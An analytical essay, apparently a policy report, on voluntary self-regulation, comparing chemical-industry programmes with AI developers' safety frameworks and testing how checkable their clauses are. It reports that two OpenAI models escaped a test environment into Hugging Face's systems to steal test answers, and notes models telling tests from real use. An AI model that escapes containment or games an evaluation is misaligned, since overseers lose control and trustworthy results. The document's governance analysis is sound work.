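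King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that factories have had to report since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and ran about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and type of production.

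Members polluted more than similar companies to begin with, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. In the firm-level estimate, the difference was about a ninth of a standard deviation per year. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that test depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, and more confident that members had not improved faster than non-members.

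The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Adjusted for differences between firms, non-members' annual improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' was about 2 points higher. One possible explanation is that Responsible Care drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme may have done some good that would not show up in a comparison of members with non-members.

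Members did benefit from joining. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that a chemical accident at one firm also harmed other firms, and that this harm decreased after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox warned that a shared programme can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike, so that a polluter could enjoy the better reputation without paying for new equipment.

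### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

Responsible Care also covered plant safety, where the results look better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. They counted an accident as serious if at least one person died or three went to hospital.

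The raw figures show the opposite. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for a talk, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year at member plants and 1.12 at the others. Companies with dangerous plants may have been more likely to join, so the researchers looked for something that affected joining but not accidents. They chose the share of a firm's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required firms to control those pollutants, which made the programme's pollution code cheaper to accept for firms with a high share.

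The size of the estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that without Responsible Care the member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other plants. It was also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimate for fatal accidents was not significant. Matching member plants with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The evidence that membership reduced accidents is reasonable, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

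The same two economists found, however, that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by an average of 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. So the same companies, under the same association with the same weak enforcement, seem to have carried out one part of the programme and neglected another.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by costs and benefits. Preventing accidents saves a company money on liability and insurance, and can depend largely on managers paying attention. Workers also want safe plants. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the company may gain little from it, since several of the pollutants were unregulated. In the adoption model's terms, safety had a high b and a low c, while pollution control had the reverse. This is the best support for the model among these studies, although the explanation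 came after the results and nobody measured b and c for each plant.

### What outside certification changed

In response to this research, the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it also required independent auditors to certify every member's management system. Under the model, a rise in q should have improved behaviour.

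Third-party certification apparently didn't reduce emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small effect, and certification may have had less to add by then. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an earlier draft of the emissions study, reported that law already covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

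Another explanation follows from the model. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the standard didn't specify how far emissions had to fall. Certification made it easier to see whether the system existed, but s stayed near zero for any particular level of pollution. An audit of an AI developer could have the same weakness if the auditor checked that a risk committee met every month but the framework didn't specify which risks the committee should refuse.

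Nuclear power is the usual counterexample. King and Lenox cite research crediting the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with large safety improvements. The institute had a government regulator behind it, and twice gave the regulator its private assessment of a plant. One of these disclosures led to a shutdown. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups and on impartial compliance checks. Nuclear operators faced both a large L and a high q, while a chemical company that broke its pledge had little to fear from its own trade association.

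### ISO 14001 certificates

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems. To get a certificate, a company sets environmental goals, assigns people to pursue them, and keeps records. An outside auditor then checks the system. Like Responsible Care, the standard doesn't set a maximum level of pollution. Two factories can therefore hold the same certificate while one uses its system every day and the other only updates the paperwork before each audit.

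Aravind and Christmann (2011) separated these two kinds of factory by measuring how well certified facilities had implemented the standard. Certified facilities as a group performed no better environmentally than uncertified ones. High-quality implementers did perform better, but low-quality implementers, which Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes as firms that had not put much time or money into maintaining their systems, did not. Outsiders could therefore learn very little about a facility's environmental performance from the certificate alone. The study doesn't prove that careful implementation caused the better performance, because well-run factories might have been cleaner even without the standard.

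Boiral (2007) found something similar in case studies of nine certified organisations. There were gaps between what managers said about the standard and what people did, and the organisations had adapted the standard to their own aims and constraints, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

Other research found real improvement. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues review the literature and identify Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the two most systematic studies. Both compared certified and uncertified facilities over time and found that the certified ones cut their emissions more. Russo (2009) found that emissions fell the longer a facility operated under the standard. Vidovic and colleagues give less weight to several earlier favourable studies because those studies relied on questionnaires, in some cases probably answered by the managers who had chosen to seek certification.

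The literature review in *Does environmental management system certification affect green innovation performance?* also finds mixed results in more recent work. One favourable study it cites, by Arocena and colleagues, covered 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018 and found that certification reduced carbon intensity and raised profits. If following the standard made those companies more profitable, then b was large, and the model would predict the reduction in carbon intensity.

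These results rule out the most pessimistic version of the prediction, that voluntary standards are always for show, because some companies do carry out the expensive parts. But outsiders could establish this only because they had emissions data that did not depend on the certificate. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI safety has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory for, say, how carefully each company restricts internal use of its models.

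### What the model omits

**Staff conviction.** An engineer who thinks a test is important may run it even if nobody outside the company would know. The contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does some careful work for no extra pay, and the model's results depend on this assumption. In the worked example, the loosely worded internal safeguards fell short by 10.6 million. The developer would still keep them if dropping them would make several senior researchers resign and replacing them would cost 11 million. Staff who object might also tell outsiders about an omission, which would raise q.

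Fear of accidents can give a developer reason to keep safeguards. The loss L comes from breaking a promise, but an accident can ruin a company that promised nothing. If the internal safeguards reduced the chance of a two-billion-dollar accident by one percentage point, they would be worth $20 million to the developer, enough to justify them even with loose wording. The Responsible Care results suggest that this motive can be strong. It is weaker for dangers that managers have never seen, because they may put the probability at zero, and it covers only the company's own losses.

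Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm to other people, because courts can make it pay for that harm. The effect on the written framework is less clear. If claimants can use a broken promise as evidence, a lawyer may advise the developer to make fewer or vaguer promises. And if a court treats having a policy as a sign of care, the developer can benefit from publishing one without following it.

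**Customers who ask for safety.** A hospital might refuse to buy a model without evidence that it gives safe medical advice, and a bank might ask how the developer protects the bank's data. Such customers raise b for the safeguards that protect them. They have less reason to ask whether a foreign government could steal the model's weights, because a theft would mostly harm other people.

These omissions also make the model easy to defend against contrary evidence. Nobody publishes b or L, so a defender could explain any safeguard that a developer kept by assuming that the staff believed in it or the managers feared an accident. The evidence would count against the model only if it showed that developers regularly kept expensive, hidden and loosely worded safeguards that brought them little benefit, while skipping cheap ones that everybody could see.

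## What AI developers have adopted and what they have left out

In all twelve published safety frameworks, companies promise safeguards on released models, some form of oversight and a process for revising the framework. Only six frameworks contain conditions for halting both development and deployment. Finding out whether companies keep their promises is much harder, and the most thorough study of their conduct could score only what they had chosen to publish.

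### Nine elements in twelve frameworks

In December 2025 METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements that such policies tend to share.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
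| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Elicitation, the element most often missing, means trying to bring out everything a model can do during a test, for instance by giving it tools or by testing a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that skips this may wrongly conclude that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, and an outsider who reads the result may not be able to tell that the testers didn't push the model hard enough. Elicitation is also getting harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Because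 elicitation takes a lot of work and is hard for outsiders to see, the adoption model predicts that developers will tend to drop it.

A few companies account for most of the gaps. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Cohere's lacks five, Naver's and Nvidia's lack four each, xAI's lacks three, Magic's lacks two and Amazon's lacks one.

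A framework that lacks an element in the table is not always narrow, because METR based its list on what the policies had in common, and the Seoul text does not require elicitation. The text does cover halting, since companies promised in it not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky. Only the six complete frameworks include both parts of that promise. Magic and Nvidia could reply that they don't need a separate rule for deployment because a model they stop developing will never reach customers. Amazon, Naver and xAI can't make that argument, because their frameworks would let them keep training a dangerous model and using it internally as long as they did not release it.

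METR counted whether a framework included an element, regardless of how strong the element was. It credits Amazon, Naver and OpenAI with conditions for halting deployment. Amazon says it will not deploy a model that crosses a threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place. Naver writes only that "in theory, there may be cases" in which it should hold a system back. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The accountability element is even easier to satisfy, because METR defines it as an intention to set up oversight. METR credits xAI with it, although reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework names no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

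The frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. G42's has every element but lists only biological threats and cyberattacks. Six of the twelve cover AI that automates AI research, and Meta's did not when METR read it. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR doesn't list biological weapons among the risks Cohere's framework covers, although METR used that danger to explain the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

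### Protection from thieves, but rarely from states

In eleven frameworks, developers promise to secure their model weights, even though this is expensive and outsiders can't check it. METR's excerpts show that these promises mostly concern attackers whom a company would want to keep out anyway, so they count less against the prediction than they seem to. xAI says its security is good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor". Microsoft's measures for high-risk models are meant to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, and Microsoft says that protecting more dangerous models will need further work and investment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered state-sponsored hackers only if they used broad, untargeted techniques.

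Google DeepMind bases its security levels on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. DeepMind recommends level 2 for most of its thresholds and level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

These limits resemble those in the adoption model's worked example, where the developer paid for protection against ordinary thieves but nothing stronger. G42 is an exception because its highest level requires security that can resist concerted attempts by attackers with state support. However, G42 doesn't have to spend anything on that security until one of its models becomes dangerous enough to need it.

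A more charitable reading is that if no company yet knows how to keep out a determined intelligence agency, a promise to do so would be worthless, and a framework is more useful when its developer admits this limit.

### What has changed since METR's count

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks since December 2025. METR assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's index now lists version 3.4. Google DeepMind has moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Meta published the second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed OpenAI's April 2025 framework and xAI's August 2025 framework as current.

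Some of the revisions added material. Meta's framework now covers loss of control, where people can no longer oversee or contain a model. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, among other risks. Its examples of large-scale harm are more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage, the same figures as in California's AI safety law.

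The counts for halting are probably the most out of date, because all three companies have weakened their pledges to pause. If METR decided that none of the three still had conditions for halting development, the number of frameworks with such conditions would fall from eight to five.

### How a panel graded the frameworks

In its summer 2026 index, the institute assessed the strength of each framework. It recruited seven researchers in AI and governance, gave them the evidence it had collected, and asked them to grade companies against an absolute standard instead of ranking them. Each reviewer graded only the subjects they knew well and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged the grades.

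For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D−, partly because they had dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. xAI, which had a framework, scored only one step above two companies that had published none. At least among graders like these, a minimal framework earns much less credit than a detailed one.

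The institute is not a neutral judge, because it exists partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It also marks companies in its index on whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That item is in a different part of the index, so it should not have affected the framework grades, and outside experts did the grading. But the institute chose the experts and assembled the evidence, using indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates frameworks. One panellist, David Krueger, had initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given every company higher marks for the same documents, but it is less likely that such a panel would have put xAI above Anthropic.

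The index also reports that Anthropic and Meta had most of their frameworks' policies, processes and technical safeguards in full operation, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still implementing theirs. This information came largely from the companies, and the institute could not verify it. An unfinished safeguard doesn't necessarily mean a company broke a promise, but the index doesn't identify which parts were unfinished, so outsiders can't tell whether they were the expensive ones.

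### Choosing chapters of the EU Code

In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. At the end of that month, Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI would sign only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign any of the Code. As of September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still showed xAI under one chapter and did not include Meta.

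xAI's choice is the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to avoid safety rules. It accepted the chapter written for the most advanced models and left out the two that apply to every general-purpose model. For a company that trains on huge amounts of other people's writing and pictures, the copyright chapter may well be the more expensive one. The signature is weak evidence about xAI's safety work, though. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company a D− for risk assessment.

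Refusing the Code is also less serious than ignoring the Seoul commitments, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Signing makes it simpler to show compliance, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. xAI's partial signature is therefore a declared profile. Anyone can see which chapters it left out, just as they can look up where GNU departs from POSIX, and xAI must still meet the legal obligations those chapters cover.

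Six of the twelve developers with frameworks signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral also signed the whole Code, though it had not published a framework.

### Signatories that published nothing

A missing framework is the easiest unmet commitment to verify. The Seoul signatories had until the February 2025 summit in France to produce a framework for managing severe risks, and ten months later eight of the twenty still had none.

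Forty per cent of signatories did not produce a framework, which counts against the adoption model. The model predicts that nearly all of them would produce at least a thin one, because writing a framework takes little effort compared with following it, and everyone can see when it is missing.

Mistral, one of the eight, continued to sign commitments in the meantime, and in November 2026 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak. Five months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplayed the risks of the most advanced AI.

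Z.ai's lack of a framework is harder to explain as indifference. Its chief executive signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, a far more drastic step than writing a framework. Z.ai has also signed a set of Chinese safety commitments, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the institute's reviewers described the company as deferring entirely to government guidance. It may see no need for a framework in addition to those commitments.

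### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments announced by the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stored its weights in a secure environment, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gave access only to staff who needed it.

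Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. They used only information the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13 per cent.

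| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to show where content came from | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find faults) | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
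| Security for model weights | 17% or 23% |

Weight security comes last on both of the figures the paper gives for it. The summary figure is 17 per cent, with eleven companies at zero, while the detailed scores average 23 per cent, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores and zero in the summary.

Watermarking's top score is inflated because half the companies don't make models that produce sound or images and so passed automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent, which would still put watermarking first.

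The figure for weight security has a bigger problem, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the commitment. A company that had excellent security but kept quiet about it to avoid helping attackers would score the same as a company with none. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Several signatories also hardly developed models, so they had few weights to protect.

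Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this. They reply that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without weakening their defences. That is a reasonable criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show how good their security was. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero for weight security, then published frameworks in early 2025, shortly after the study's cut-off, that described how they would protect their weights. Each might have scored better a few months later without having changed its security.

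The study is more informative where secrecy can't explain the result. All sixteen companies published information about what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations, even though the companies had promised both and both are equally visible. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score for capabilities to market forces, since companies have to tell customers what a model can do in order to sell it.

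Secrecy is also unlikely to explain the low score for rewards, because a reward for finding flaws only works if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero, including Salesforce. It claimed credit for its existing reward programme, but the researchers gave it none because the company hadn't said the programme covered AI systems.

All sixteen companies got credit for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models. Other companies may have shared such information privately, so the real gap could be smaller.

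The scores also depend on judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 per cent, whereas two people tossing coins would have agreed on about half. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as "protecting children". An earlier investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues describe, instead asked the first seven signatories what they had done. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues also found that companies did well on watermarks and badly on rewards, but in their study red-teaming scored well below information sharing.

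### Late reports and missing tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

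The disagreement is over whether a promise to report on public releases covers an experimental version that the public can use, not over the facts. Publishing the card required very little of Google, which had previously done better than most developers. Wang and colleagues credited it with publishing safety evaluations for its flagship model at the end of 2024. A three-week delay is a much smaller failing than never publishing, but a safety report would be most useful in those weeks, when people first try out a new model.

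Companies have also left gaps in their testing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, such as plan a biological attack. The reviewers also found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to internal use of a model, and it said the testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

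Most of these omissions don't break any commitment the companies made. They do fit the prediction about cost, since an uplift trial needs many participants, expert supervision and time. OpenAI's case also shows that disclosure can count against a company, since the others may have tested just as late without saying so.

### Private benefit matters more than visibility

The adoption model predicted that developers would keep easy, visible commitments and drop demanding, hidden ones. Visibility seems to matter less than the model implied. Eight Seoul signatories failed to publish a document that everyone was expecting, and six of the other twelve left half or all of the halting promise out of their public documents.

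The most likely reason for the omissions is that nobody punished the developers for them. Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no formal penalty. If customers and governments don't react either, the loss from a proven breach (L in the model) is close to zero, so it makes no difference how visible the omission is. The rule then becomes b ≥ c, and a developer adopts any measure whose benefit to it at least equals the cost.

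That simpler rule fits most of the evidence. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it. Safeguards on a released model prevent scandals and lawsuits, and protection against ordinary thieves keeps the weights away from competitors. Halting a project or handing confidential findings to a government mainly benefits other people. Rewards for reporting flaws don't fit the rule as well. They are fairly cheap and help a company fix its own products, yet half the companies had no score for them.

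This explanation came after the results, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's did for the chemical industry. Nobody has measured b or c for any of these commitments. Company size could also explain some of the pattern. The six highest scorers in the White House study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. These companies may take safety more seriously than the others, or they may have more staff to write about it.

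AI differs from the browser case because the leading developers have the more complete frameworks. Internet Explorer could set the working standard for P3P because it was the dominant product. Among AI developers, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have the frameworks with the most missing elements, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include all nine. A leading developer is unlikely to copy Cohere. Weaker commitments from the leaders would matter far more, but they wouldn't show up in the element counts as long as some version of each clause remained.

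The part of the prediction about hidden safeguards is still untested. The eleven promises of weight security don't count against it, because a promise takes almost no effort until someone has to carry it out. The low disclosure scores could reflect either secrecy or neglect, so they don't support it either. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, because the companies rarely disclose it.

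## Whether the wording is tight enough to show an omission

Outsiders can show that a developer broke a promise only if the promise is specific enough to tell what would break it. Many promises in safety frameworks are too vague for that. For example, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels, but even someone who knew everything about the model couldn't tell whether releasing it broke that rule. The best-documented dispute over a framework so far, which concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, was almost entirely about wording.

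### What makes a clause checkable

A fully checkable clause has a trigger (the condition that requires the developer to act), an act (what it must then do), a deadline, published evidence that it did so, and a judge other than the developer. An invented clause with all five might read: "If a model answers more than 60 per cent of a named virology test correctly, the company will put a named set of safeguards in place before release and publish its test results within 14 days. An outside laboratory will decide whether the safeguards are good enough."

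Without the 60 per cent threshold, the company could say the rule never applied. Without the named safeguards, it could count whatever it had already done, and without a deadline, it could say it was still working on them. Tighter wording therefore raises s in the adoption model, while published evidence raises q by letting outsiders see what the company did.

Who judges compliance matters most when the rest of the clause is unclear. If a clause requires a company to publish a document by 1 March, anyone can tell whether it did without a tribunal.

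### Four clauses from OpenAI

The table applies these five points to four clauses from OpenAI documents. The first two come from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The clause on halting development comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's older safety framework. The clause on alerts comes from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post about new safety measures.

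| Clause | Trigger | Act | Deadline | Published evidence | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't release a model above "acceptable" risk | Undefined | Reduce the risk "sufficiently" | Before release | Some details | None |
| Publish changes to the framework | Any "material" update | Clear | 30 days | The published changes | None, but hardly needed |
| Halt development of a model with Critical abilities | Partly defined | Clear, but easy to end | At once | Some details | None |
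| Pause an AI's activity after a serious alert | Fairly clear | Clear | 30 minutes | None promised | None |

OpenAI doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, either with a number or with a list of conditions. It considers the scale and probability of harm, asks whether its safeguards are sufficient, and allows for "appropriate safety margins". But it describes the safeguards as a way of bringing risk down to acceptable levels, so deciding whether they are sufficient already requires knowing what level is acceptable. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for some dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but it doesn't say that any tier is too dangerous to release.

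OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and to publish "details" of its assessments, but it doesn't promise to publish the full justification. An outsider could probably prove a breach only with an internal document in which OpenAI called the risk unacceptable before releasing the model. A whistleblower or a lawsuit might produce one.

### Clauses with numbers

The 30-day rule in the same framework is much easier to check. When OpenAI makes a material update, it must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Anyone who has saved the old version can compare it with the new one and count the days. OpenAI could argue that a change was not material, but that argument would excuse few omissions.

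OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. All three deadlines concern documents, which are easy to produce, and none of them would require OpenAI to run a dangerous-capability test or hold back a model. The adoption model would predict this, because a developer risks little by making a tight promise about something easy to do. A more innocent explanation is that it's easier to put a date on a report than on a scientific judgement.

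A number doesn't help much if outsiders can't measure what it applies to. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for speeding up AI research if it produces a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Outsiders know when OpenAI releases its models but not how long the work behind them took, and OpenAI would decide what counted as a generation.

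The 30-minute rule on alerts governs what OpenAI does rather than what it writes. If its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of that used by the model activity it covers. But only OpenAI sees the alerts. The rule also appears in a blog post as part of the "current implementation", so the company could change it without revising either framework.

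### Halting at the Critical level

Pausing development is expensive, so the wording of the clause that requires it matters. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the clause lets work resume once these are written down, even if they are not yet in place, although another part of the framework requires adequate safeguards during development.

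People began to argue about the clause in July 2026. During a test, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted several people who thought that the models had probably reached the Critical level. One of them, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, also saw room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the definition.

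In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a separate model, Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold. By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. Whether that kept the promise to "halt further development" depends on when OpenAI finished specifying its Critical standards and whether they were good enough, which OpenAI decides.

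OpenAI slowed down at considerable expense, even though the clause was loose enough that the company might have avoided doing so. This counts against the idea that developers will always use vague wording to escape a costly promise. But the Hugging Face break-in had put OpenAI under heavy scrutiny, and it might have done so even without the clause.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Other developers' frameworks have similar problems. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the Future of Life Institute used, published a much more detailed assessment of the twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a supporting quotation and reasoning for each of the 780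 scores.

Anthropic's framework scored highest in SaferAI's assessment, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8. The median was 18. METR had found all nine common elements in Anthropic's framework, so a framework can cover every expected subject and still get only about a third of SaferAI's marks. SaferAI looked for some things that METR didn't, such as a senior executive in charge of risk, but it also gave low marks for commitments that were too vague.

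| Area | Median score | Score for combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |

The typical framework was strongest on treating risks and weakest on identifying them, though only five points separate the two. The right-hand column shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because companies can borrow methods from older industries, but they may have to wait for risk analysis methods that researchers are still developing.

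All twelve frameworks scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Five months later, OpenAI's new framework used "acceptable" in the same way. Most companies also used "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Seven scored zero on internal audit, so they had not committed even to a check by their own auditors.

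Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. They suggest the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own practices than for holding them to account.

The exact scores deserve some caution. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. Frameworks lost marks both for leaving out a subject and for treating it vaguely, so the median of 18 per cent doesn't mean that outsiders could check 18 per cent of the clauses. But the finding about vague wording doesn't depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria, because anyone can read the phrases SaferAI quotes.

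### The case for flexible wording

A developer can't write a precise trigger for an ability that nobody knows how to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about an OpenAI policy blueprint for governing advanced AI, whose main requirements depended on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control, and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving room for discretion may be sensible while the science is so uncertain.

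Existing tests can also give conflicting results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the security firm Irregular reported that the model succeeded in 86 per cent of its attempts at one group of simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in another suite, which tested whether it could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. A framework with a fixed pass mark on only one of these tests would not have taken the other result into account.

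Fixed thresholds also go out of date. In July 2025 OpenAI rebuilt its set of hacking challenges, partly to remove trivial tasks, and between August 2025 and February 2026 it added new simulated networks with three releases. If its framework had named a score on the early 2025 tests, OpenAI would have had to rewrite the clause within months. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. OpenAI says this was well before any model approached the abilities the framework describes.

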